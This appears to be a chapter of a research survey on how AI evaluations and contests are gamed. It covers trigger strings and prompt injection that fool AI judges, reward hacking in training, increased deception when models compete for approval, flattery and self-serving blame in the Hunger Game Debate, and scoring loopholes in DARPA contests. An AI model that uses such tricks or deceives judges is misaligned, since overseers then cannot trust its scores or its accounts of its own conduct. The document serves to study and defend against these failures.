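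The panel got 72.0% of the items right, and its best member got 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns were predicted to get about 94%. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving better judges more weight, or using other established methods of combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

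Panels can still be useful, since organisers don't know in advance which judge will be best. Kohli notes that earlier work found panels better than the *average* judge. The ranking of judges also changes from task to task. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all the study's question sets.

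Organisers who test judges against human verdicts also need to allow for chance agreement. If a judge and a person agree on a share *p* of pairs and would agree on a share *c* by chance, *Cohen's kappa* is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because 84.9% agreement with three equally likely verdicts would give a kappa of 0.77. The percentage leaves out pairs that the humans called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

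### Answers with no content

The biases described so far can shift a close result, but some entries have won without answering the question at all. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model", a program that returned the same text for every question. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, the judge, a version of GPT-4, compared each entrant's answers with its own. The null model won 86.5% of these comparisons after the correction for length.

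The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the real question and answers appeared to end early and a new comparison written by the researchers took their place. The researchers designed the text to work in either position, so swapping the order of the answers gave no protection. They then refined it by automatic search on other public questions, without seeing the ones in the benchmark. Rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text did not reliably stop the attack.

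Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that giving the judge a *reference answer* often doesn't make such tricks harder, even though the judge then only has to decide whether an entry matches a known solution. They discovered the problem when a model they were training began to produce only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the judge kept marking them correct. They then gave a range of judges ten such entries, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of reasoning questions. None of the entries contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error.

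| Judge | Average rate of false passes | Highest rate for any entry and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Judge retrained by Zhao and colleagues (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge on 160,000 ordinary examples plus the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, each labelled wrong. None of these sentences was one of the ten test entries. The retrained judge still agreed with human graders as often as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.90, so it had not learned to reject everything.

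A simpler fix is to hide the question and show the judge only the entry and the reference answer. On school arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's false passes from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer, false passes fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the average false-pass rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

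Later searches found more triggers. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) lists dozens of short, meaningless strings, many of them fragments of program code, that can reverse a judge's verdict. Some new strings work even on retrained judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports one search that pushed false passes above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, which it treats as an upper bound. More realistic strings added to an answer succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges based on Llama, and at most 23% of the time on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

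A model trained on a judge's verdicts can find a trigger by trial and error, even if its developer isn't looking for one, as happened to Zhao and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten training runs against one judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In another experiment, a rigged scorer accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's real success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it, because honest answers earned more reward. A repair that makes a trick unreliable may therefore be enough to stop a model from learning it in training, though an entrant with no honest answer would still gain by trying it.

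An entry can also contain instructions addressed to the judge, which is called *prompt injection*. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attack that repeatedly adjusts such text to make it work. The attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against single judges. It succeeded 39.4% of the time against panels of three different models, 26.8% against panels of five and 19.3% against panels of seven. Panels seem to help more against prompt injection than against ordinary mistakes, because text tuned to one model often fails on another. They don't protect completely, since attacks built for one freely downloadable model worked on others 50% to 63% of the time.

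### Failures that read like successes

AI judges are also likely to pass genuine attempts that failed. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a set of mathematics problems, a fixed program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. One specialised judge leaned the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. When judges do lean towards acceptance, their errors help entrants that present a failure convincingly.

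A customer-service agent may politely confirm a booking that never went through. A fixed scoring program can check the booking database, while the judge usually reads only the conversation. Organisers often give the judge a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, so that it checks specific points instead of forming a general impression, though the rubric may still include points for polish.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used true outcomes to improve the judge's rubric. They collected records of agents at work, along with whether each attempt had succeeded. A model judged some of the records, examined its mistakes and rewrote the rubric, and the researchers kept the version whose verdicts best matched the true outcomes on a separate set. They then froze the rubric and tested it on new tasks without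 showing the judge the outcomes.

On customer-service tasks, the judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts with a general rubric and 11.5% with the method's criteria. This is a reduction of one third, or three attempts, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. Overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. The method is promising mainly because people can read and correct the resulting criteria, but a larger test would be needed to show that it reliably prevents false passes.

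### Training to please an audience

When a judge can't check claims, an entrant may gain by making them up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win approval in competition. In three simulated contests, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

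For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all the audience members, each with a different biography. One form of training taught the model to imitate the winning messages, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new items. GPT-4o checked the messages against the original product descriptions, candidate biographies and articles, and people checked a sample of its decisions.

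The table gives the results for training with comments, which produced larger gains on average. "Deceptive" means misrepresentation of the product in sales and disinformation in the other two contests.

| Contest | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
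| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

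The paper's summary makes the link between sales gains and deception look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point sales gain, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41% of messages, a relative rise of 5.7%. Qwen's largest relative rise in misrepresentation on the sales task, 57%, came with a sales gain of less than a tenth of a point. Training for approval often increased deception, but more deception did not reliably bring more votes, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

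The gains carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. The audience chose between the messages without checking them against the source. Organisers could have a separate checker compare each claim with the source and disqualify false entries before anyone votes. El and Zou did not test this, but their checker shows that a model can do much of the comparison.

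### Debate before a judge

In a debate, each entrant has a reason to check the other's claims for the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such contests in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every statement and the opponent needs to expose only one.

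In software repair, for instance, one debater might claim that a repair works for every input. The judge cannot test every input, but the opponent can name one that crashes the program, and the judge needs to run only that one. Irving and colleagues formalize this argument. A judge who can make only quick checks and reads one unopposed argument can settle only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle a class of problems believed to be much larger, including deciding who can force a win in many complicated games.

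Real debaters aren't perfect, and Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can offer a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge where the argument fails.

The best-known experimental support comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and software marked which quotations really came from the story. AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which suggests that persuasion helped the truthful side more.

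Debate's advantage depends on the task. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and other questions, as well as on texts that only the debaters could read. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the text was hidden from them, but the results were mixed when they could see everything the debaters saw. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that models debating without a judge often abandoned correct answers to agree with their peers.

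*The Hunger Game Debate* tested whether the stakes themselves can spoil a debate. Four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a question over several rounds. In each round, every model read all earlier proposals and wrote a new one. In the competitive version, the instructions said that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, that the loser would receive nothing and be "removed from the platform", and that completing the task came first.

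An AI judge rated every proposal for exaggerated claims about its own quality, attacks on opponents, inflammatory language and flattery. The researchers combined the ratings into an *over-competition* score. With competitive instructions, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual questions that required a search, from 0.25 to 1.15 on open research questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. Most of the increase came from exaggeration, inflammatory language and attacks.

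The work also got worse. Accuracy on the factual questions fell from 24% to 20%. Factual reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.50 to 0.26 for the essays and from 0.28 to 0.10 for the research proposals. The much larger effect on open questions fits the theory of debate, because an opponent has less to refute a false claim with when there is no checkable answer. The instructions always contained both the zero-sum rule and the threat of removal, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the decline.

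Adding a fair judge, which scored every proposal after each round and gave advice on matters such as correctness and clarity, cut over-competition on essays from 1.18 to 0.71. On research questions, over-competition fell from 1.15 to 0.55 and factual reliability rose from 0.10 to 0.21. But accuracy on the factual questions fell from 20% to 10%. The researchers suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge too early and discouraged the guesses needed in a hard search.

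A biased judge praised some models and criticised others regardless of what they wrote. This reduced attacks and inflammatory language but greatly increased flattery of the judge, especially from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Over-competition also fell when the models voted on each other's proposals, although over the rounds they increasingly marked rivals down to save themselves.

Afterwards, the researchers told each model once that it had won and once that it had lost, regardless of the actual result, and asked why it had competed so hard. o3 blamed the rules 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost. Grok 4 answered similarly, while Claude Opus 4 blamed the rules more often when told it had won. Each model was explaining the same debate both times, so organisers have little reason to rely on such explanations when deciding whether an entrant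 broke the rules.

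## Records of contests designed to do no harm

Contest records show what competitors do when they have months to study the rules and large prizes to win, but not how the same teams would have behaved under different rules. However, when organisers publish the raw results, anyone can recalculate the scores and see which strategies the scoring favoured.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven computer systems competed in Las Vegas to break and repair software without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran this contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, and paid the top three teams $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Each system received programs it had never seen, all with planted weaknesses. It could write patches to repair its own copy of a program, and exploits that attacked a rival's copy to prove that a weakness was real.

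The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. It offered only seven basic operations, such as sending and receiving data, and had no file storage. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that entrants submitted their exploits to the organisers, who ran them, so no entrant attacked another directly. UC Santa Barbara's article about the team, *cyber gladiators*, adds that guards and an air gap (no outside network connection) protected the machines. The entrants were also specialised systems, unlike the general-purpose agents that left their sandboxes in some cyber tests in 2026.

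An exploit written for one of these programs was useless elsewhere, because the program existed only in the contest. The skill of writing exploits is easier to apply outside the contest. Team Shellphish later published its whole system, which can also attack and repair ordinary Linux programs if they use very few of the operating system's functions.

For each program in each round, an entrant scored

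100 × availability × security × evaluation

*Availability* ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the entrant's own copy still worked without using much more time or memory. *Security* was 2 if no rival exploited that copy during the round and 1 if any did. *Evaluation* was 1 plus the fraction of rivals whose copies the entrant exploited. A perfect score was therefore 400 points. The organisers multiplied the three parts so that excelling at only one would not be enough to win, as they explain in *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018).

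Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, so its availability and score fell to 0. The organisers meant this to reflect the harm downtime causes in real life. Rivals could also use that round to download the patched program and look for remaining weaknesses.

An entrant that did nothing avoided this penalty. Its programs worked as supplied, so it earned 200 points for each one that nobody exploited and 100 for each of the others. The same strategy had scored 0 in the qualifying event, where the organisers attacked every submitted program with their own exploits and gave a security score of 0 to any program that resisted none of them.

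The organisers' exploits also protected the qualifier from collusion. Anyone could enter online, so a team might have registered fake competitors to submit exploits that only the main team knew how to block, much as Southampton's helpers supported their leader in the prisoner's dilemma tournament. Price and colleagues therefore gave a program no security points for blocking rivals' exploits unless it also blocked at least one of the organisers'. They dropped their own exploits for the final because they expected entrants to keep changing their programs, which would probably stop those exploits from working.

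### Whether an idle entrant would have placed third

After the final, Team Shellphish calculated that an entrant that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678 points, slightly more than the score that won the team third prize. fuzyll (2016) had already reached a similar result in *the only winning move*, a pseudonymous analysis of the data DARPA released.

| Entrant | Points |
|---|---|
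| ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| TECHx | 262,036 |
| *Idle entrant, fuzyll's estimate* | *258,500* |
| *Idle entrant, Team Shellphish's estimate* | *255,678* |
| Shellphish | 254,452 |
| DeepRed | 251,759 |
| CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| CSDS | 246,437 |
| Disekt | 236,248 |

fuzyll's figure is based on the number of programs in play in each of the 96 rounds, which adds up to 1,422. At 200 points each, an idle entrant that nobody could exploit would have earned 284,400. In 259 of the 1,422 cases, at least one entrant exploited a rival's copy, and fuzyll assumed that the same exploit would have worked on an idle entrant. Subtracting 100 points for each of those cases leaves 258,500.

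Team Shellphish's estimate is lower partly because the team assumed that once anyone had exploited a program, the idle entrant's copy would be exploited in every later round too.

A breakdown in the winning system, ForAllSecure's Mayhem, happened to test fuzyll's scores for an imaginary idle entrant. Mayhem failed about halfway through and did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. In 24 of the last 25 rounds, its score in fuzyll's table exactly matches the idle entrant's. Mayhem still won because of its earlier lead.

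Third place is less certain than the points total. Both estimates leave the other teams' scores unchanged, although rivals would have gained up to 33 points each time they exploited a program the idle entrant had left unpatched. Some exploits may also have failed only because every rival had patched the program. Team Shellphish considers this unlikely to matter much, because ForAllSecure patched only ten programs and so left most of its copies open to attack.

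Measurement error also affected the scores. In the first round of each program, before anyone could install a patch, all entrants should have had the same availability. Team Shellphish found that the averages ranged from 0.9824 for itself to 0.9985 for the luckiest team. If an idle entrant had averaged 0.9824 throughout, fuzyll's figure of 258,500 would fall to about 253,950, just below Shellphish's actual score. An idle entrant would probably have finished third, and if not, close to third.

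### Why patching lost points

A team that patched a program usually lost 200 points for the round the program was offline, and the patch saved 100 points in each later round in which it stopped an exploit. Patching therefore raised a team's score only if the patch stopped exploits in more than two rounds. Entrants exploited only 20 of the final's 82 sets of programs, so most patches protected programs that no entrant exploited.

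Based on the qualifier and practice rounds, Team Shellphish had expected exploits for about 70% of the 82 sets. It produced patches for 78 of them, then withdrew 17 because they broke the program or slowed it too much. The team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points while programs were offline. By its own calculation, it would have come second with 267,065 points if it had never patched, and first with 271,506 if it had patched each program only after launching its own exploit against it. Both figures assume that rivals would have behaved the same way.

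In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Iannacone and Bridges (2019) treat the idle entrant as a warning that measuring security with one number can reward the wrong behavior. They add that the result may have been accurate, if automatic patching disrupted services so much that it was not yet worth using. fuzyll similarly defends the contest's design, arguing that an idle entrant did well because the task was hard and the systems were immature.

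This defence works if the score was meant to show how well each service fared during the contest. But DARPA's stated goal was to develop systems that could find and repair flaws, and an idle entrant does neither. Its points would have depended on the weakness of its rivals' attacks. If the organisers had kept using their own exploits in the final, they could have counted every unpatched program as exploited, because those exploits would still have worked on the original programs even if they stopped working on patched ones. An idle entrant would then have earned 142,200 points. Active entrants would also have lost points for programs they left unpatched, but they could have recovered many of those points by patching. Price and colleagues accept that using the organisers' exploits might have given teams more reason to defend their programs.

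### Other ways to win points

The availability score was meant to encourage precise repairs rather than general defences that merely hid a flaw, so Price and colleagues deducted points for extra memory and processing time. But the contest programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. To allow for this, the organisers padded each program with a PDF file and a calculation on its contents, neither of which the program needed. During testing, some teams worked out that they could remove the padding and use the freed memory and processing time for general defences. Figures the organisers published show that many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals.

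This was gaming in the sense used here because the teams kept their availability points without making the precise repairs those points were meant to reward. Price and colleagues conclude that a limit on resources can't enforce precise repairs in small programs. Larger programs would have made the padding unnecessary.

The organisers had also kept the exact availability formula secret, partly to prevent gaming. Teams knew that they could use 5% more time and memory without penalty, but not what happened beyond that. Some guessed wrongly, and all but two teams avoided network filters, which block suspicious traffic, because they couldn't predict the penalty. Secrecy discouraged a legitimate defence but didn't stop teams from discovering the padding. The organisers now advise telling competitors exactly what the scorer measures. This is consistent with Kleinberg and Raghavan's doubts about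 secret rules.

One team found a way to lower its rivals' scores. Its exploits first stole the secret data that earned points, then sent the rival's program into an endless loop. The loop used up processing time on the machine that ran all the rival's programs, so it could make the others less available too. The organisers had limited the number of exploits per round to stop entrants from flooding each other with traffic, but this method needed only one. The organisers did not measure how many points it cost the victims. Running each program on a separate machine, or stopping a program as soon as an exploit succeeded, would have limited the damage.

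Failed exploits carried no penalty, and an entrant could launch up to ten per round against each rival's copy of a program. When one team had no working exploit, it guessed at the secret data, and it was right once. The strategy still hurt the team, because at least twice its system replaced a working exploit with guesses.

Another team added a fake weakness to most of its patches. The weakness appeared when rivals analysed the program with common tools, but nobody could reach it on the contest's hardware. Several rivals wasted exploits on it. The decoy is hard to call gaming, since misleading attackers is a normal part of defence and it did make the team's programs harder to exploit.

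### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 removed physical danger by simulating the whole contest. Agents flew virtual F-16s in close-range fights against each other, and the winner then fought a human pilot. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation for DARPA. According to the laboratory's article, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the purpose was to find out whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres.

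The organisers drew a cone in front of each aircraft instead of simulating a gun and its bullets. An opponent inside the cone took damage, and an aircraft that took enough damage lost. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, beat the human pilot in all five fights.

When pilots practise dogfighting in real aircraft, they must stay at least 500 feet apart and may fire only from certain angles. The simulation left out both rules. The agents and the human pilot routinely flew in ways the rules forbid, including close passes that could have killed both pilots in real life.

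Whether this was gaming depends on what the contest was supposed to measure. Nobody broke the contest's rules. The training rules exist to protect pilots in practice, and an enemy would not follow them, so an agent that exploits a risky angle of attack may be showing a skill that matters in combat. The human was also free to ignore the training rules, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as the product of a loophole that only the agent used.

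A simulated collision is far less serious than a real one. An agent trained only on simulated losses learns to protect the aircraft and pilot only as far as this affects its score, while a human pilot may bring habits from flights where a mistake is fatal. The cone also made shooting easier than it is with a gun, whose bullets take time to reach a moving target. The article concludes that agents could surpass human experts. The trials support this for the simulated game, though with only one human opponent, and give weaker evidence about fights between real aircraft.

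The same DARPA programme later flew AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The agents had to obey safety rules that the simulation had omitted, and safety pilots on board could take over. A points penalty is not enough to enforce such rules, because an agent may accept the penalty when a close pass wins the fight, so a separate system or a person must be able to stop the manoeuvre.

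### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to automated hacking with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and cut 42 entrants to seven finalists. This time the entrants could use large language models, and worked on real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The final lasted about 143 hours. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective based on the organisers' records and the teams' code.

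The organisers planted flaws in copies of the software. Most of the flaws were new, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training, but they were modelled on ones that developers had already fixed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, explains that entrants had no internet access apart from approved language models and the resources needed to build their systems. Each entrant worked alone on the organisers' copies instead of attacking rivals, which removed the opportunity for sabotage that had existed in the 2016 final.

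Using real software created another risk. Besides the planted flaws, the finalists found 25 previously unknown ones in ten projects, and produced patches for 12 of them. Attackers could have used these flaws against people outside the contest, so the security company Kudu Dynamics worked with two other organisations to report them responsibly. Organisers who let agents search real software need a plan for reporting new flaws before the contest begins, because isolating the entrants does not protect the people who use that software.

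Entrants could make four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Discovery: an input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Repair: a patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment: a verdict on whether an automated warning describes a real flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle: a link between submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three earned full points if submitted immediately and half at the deadline. Zhang and colleagues explain that the points were meant to reflect how much of a developer's time a correct submission would save, or how much a wrong one would waste. An entrant's score on each piece of software was

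accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + report assessment + bundling)

and its final score was the sum over all of them. An idle entrant would have earned nothing.

The organisers also used earlier rounds to find mistakes in the rules. In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the entrant had found an input that triggered the flaw, which penalised systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them. For the final, the organisers tested every patch against the inputs found by all teams. They also held three unscored practice rounds.

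### What wrong submissions cost

The *accuracy multiplier* depends on *r*, the share of an entrant's submissions on a piece of software that were correct. Zhang and colleagues report that it takes off almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. These values fit the formula

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Suppose an entrant makes ten correct submissions worth 20 points in total, then adds wrong ones:

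| Wrong submissions added | Accuracy | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.938 | 18.8 |
| 15 | 40% | 0.870 | 17.4 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.684 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.344 | 6.9 |

The formula can reward some guessing. Ten wrong guesses lower this entrant's score by 1.25 points, but if one of the ten were a correct patch worth 4 points, the score would instead rise to about 23.0. Ignoring other penalties, such as those for submitting several patches for the same flaw, the guesses are worthwhile if there is more than a roughly 30% chance that one of them is right. Another ten wrong guesses would lower the score by more, because the multiplier falls faster as accuracy drops.

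The multiplier decided second place. Before it was applied, the points that Kim and colleagues list add up to 227.0 for the company Theori and 220.0 for its rival Trail of Bits. But only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, against 89% of Trail of Bits', and the multiplier cut Theori's score to 210.68 and Trail of Bits' to 219.35. Theori would have lost more if the organisers had calculated a single multiplier from its overall accuracy. They calculated one for each piece of software, and most of Theori's wrong submissions came in bursts on a few pieces.

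Theori found more flaws than Trail of Bits, 34 to 28, so a contest purely about discovery would have put Theori ahead. The actual ranking makes more sense for a contest about helping developers, because only 31.7% of Theori's patches were correct, so a developer would have had to reject about two for every one worth keeping.

Some teams adapted to the penalties by holding back uncertain work. Three teams' systems could write a patch without first finding an input to trigger the flaw, but all three delayed these patches. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and checked how well its earlier patches had done. Of the 13 automated warnings, eight were real and five were false. Trail of Bits confirmed a warning only when it had found a matching input, and it answered one, correctly. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on a language model's judgment and got ten right. Each warning was worth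 at most one point, so Trail of Bits lost few points by being cautious.

Bundles carried far more points, but those points mostly rewarded a good patch a second time. Of the 99 bundles submitted, 85 only linked a patch to an input that triggered the flaw, and entrants already had that connection because they normally built the patch from that input. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles failed because the patch was bad, and one because it linked the wrong items. Bundles made up 136 of the winner's 393 points.

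### What the final scores could show

The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between finalists to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but almost stopped scoring partway through. The most likely cause is a version of Wireshark that took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, which may have crashed systems that did not manage their storage carefully. The main scheduling computer of another finalist, Lacrosse, failed when it ran out of memory. The records are too incomplete to confirm every cause.

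The 42-b3yond-6ug team found 41 flaws, only two fewer than Team Atlanta, but it lost most of its repair points because of a bug in its submission software and finished sixth. Zhang and colleagues therefore take a high score as evidence that a system's methods worked at least to some extent, but consider a low score ambiguous on its own, because weak methods, a crash or a poor strategy could have caused it.

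To find out how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tested simple methods on the 63 flaws planted in the scored software. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something goes wrong, found 34. Given an input that triggered each flaw, a basic repair agent correctly patched 31 and Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, patched 33. The researchers conclude that an entrant applying such methods reliably throughout the contest would have finished in the top three.

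This is a more useful baseline than an idle entrant, because it shows how much of the score required advanced methods. But the conclusion may somewhat overstate how well the simple methods perform, because the researchers pointed the fuzzer at the parts of the software that contained flaws and gave the repair agents working inputs. A contest entrant had to find both while managing many tasks at once. Several of the researchers also belonged to Team Atlanta, whose system provided the fuzzer and the basic repair agent. They had good access to the evidence, but an independent group should repeat the test.

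The repair experiment also shows why the contest needed human judges. For 53 flaws, Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check: the program compiled, the triggering input no longer triggered the flaw and the functional tests succeeded. Experts rejected 20 of these patches, and 26 of the 57 that the basic agent got through the same checks. Some rejected patches put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without correcting its cause. Others stopped the crash but changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover.

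In the contest itself, people reviewed the patches after the final. Even among the finalists with high accuracy, about 16% to 21% of submitted patches were wrong. A contest that relied only on automatic checks would have given points for many of these and favoured entrants that stopped at the first patch that passed.

### Bots in a fictional election

In Capture the Narrative, a contest run by the University of New South Wales, students build bots that try to sway a fictional election on a closed social network. Real voters do not see the posts, and the bots' claims cannot damage a real candidate.

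The closed network contains the effects of false posts but does not discourage entrants from writing them. Competing for votes may encourage false posts, as it did in El and Zou's simulated elections. This would be a flaw in a contest for honest persuasion, but in a contest meant to study manipulation, false posts are part of what the organisers want to observe, provided that the posts stay inside the network.

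## Observations from game arenas and open leagues

Some competitions run for months or years without a final, and their organisers add new entrants as developers release them. These organisers see the same contest played thousands of times and can rewrite a rule after someone exploits it. They rarely change only one thing at a time, so their records show what entrants do more reliably than why they do it.

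### Kaggle Game Arena

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena, a public site where language models play strategy games against each other. The first game was chess. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every pair of models plays more than a hundred matches, and all of these matches count towards the ranking. At the launch, eight models also played a single-elimination exhibition tournament, which didn't count towards the ranking.

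A knockout tournament is a poor way to find the best model. Suppose one model wins 60% of its games against every rival, with no draws. If a single game decides each match, it wins a three-round knockout only 22% of the time. Over 100 games against one rival, it wins more games than it loses about 97% of the time.

Models in Game Arena send their moves as text to a harness that enforces the rules, so they can't edit the game's files as some models did in Palisade's chess experiment. They can still propose illegal moves. Under the launch rules, a model that did so got three more attempts, and it lost the game if all three failed. A Game Arena chess rating therefore depends both on how well a model finds good moves and on how well it keeps track of which moves are legal. Giving models a list of legal moves would separate these two abilities, but the contest would no longer test whether a model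 can follow the position by itself.

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced two more games, poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, villagers try to work out through conversation which players are werewolves. A werewolf wins by deceiving the others, so lying to them is not gaming. Models play both roles, and Kelly presents the game as a way to study deception without real-world stakes. The game measures how well a model lies when its role requires it, which is weak evidence of whether the model would deceive the competition's organisers.

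Poker results also depend on the luck of the deal. Organisers can reduce this effect by dealing the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped, much as organisers of judged contests show each pair of answers in both orders.

In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Those standings predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly calls the platform independent, but Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, helped to create it. The organisers publish the code for the harnesses and game environments, so outsiders can check them. Whoever chooses the games still has influence, since a different selection could favour other models.

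### Rules for StarCraft bots

Since 2010, programmers have entered bots, programs that play without human help, in an annual StarCraft: Brood War tournament at AIIDE, a conference on AI and digital entertainment. StarCraft is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. AIIDE (2015) describes a tournament in which the bots played around the clock for two weeks.

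Many of AIIDE's *Tournament Rules* (2025) block a particular way of winning without playing well. A bot that crashes or pauses the game loses it, so a losing bot can't avoid defeat by stopping play. Authors who crash the game on purpose face disqualification and a ban from future contests. Each author or institution may enter only one bot, a limit the organisers introduced to prevent collusion. That rule would have kept Southampton's team of helpers out of the prisoner's dilemma tournament.

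Bots may learn during the tournament by keeping notes on their opponents. A bot writes its notes to one folder and reads earlier notes from another. The organisers copy files from the first to the second only at the end of each round, when every bot has played every other bot on the current map. All bots therefore start a round with notes from the same number of earlier rounds, whatever the order of games. The rules forbid reading or writing anywhere else, and the bots have no internet access.

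The organisers have also ruled on faults in the game itself. They permit eight known tricks, such as the "mineral walk", in which workers pass through other units on their way to a mineral deposit. They forbid all other exploits and name several, including a similar walk that uses gas deposits to get past blocked entrances. A trick on neither list still needs a ruling on whether it is an exploit or a surprising tactic.

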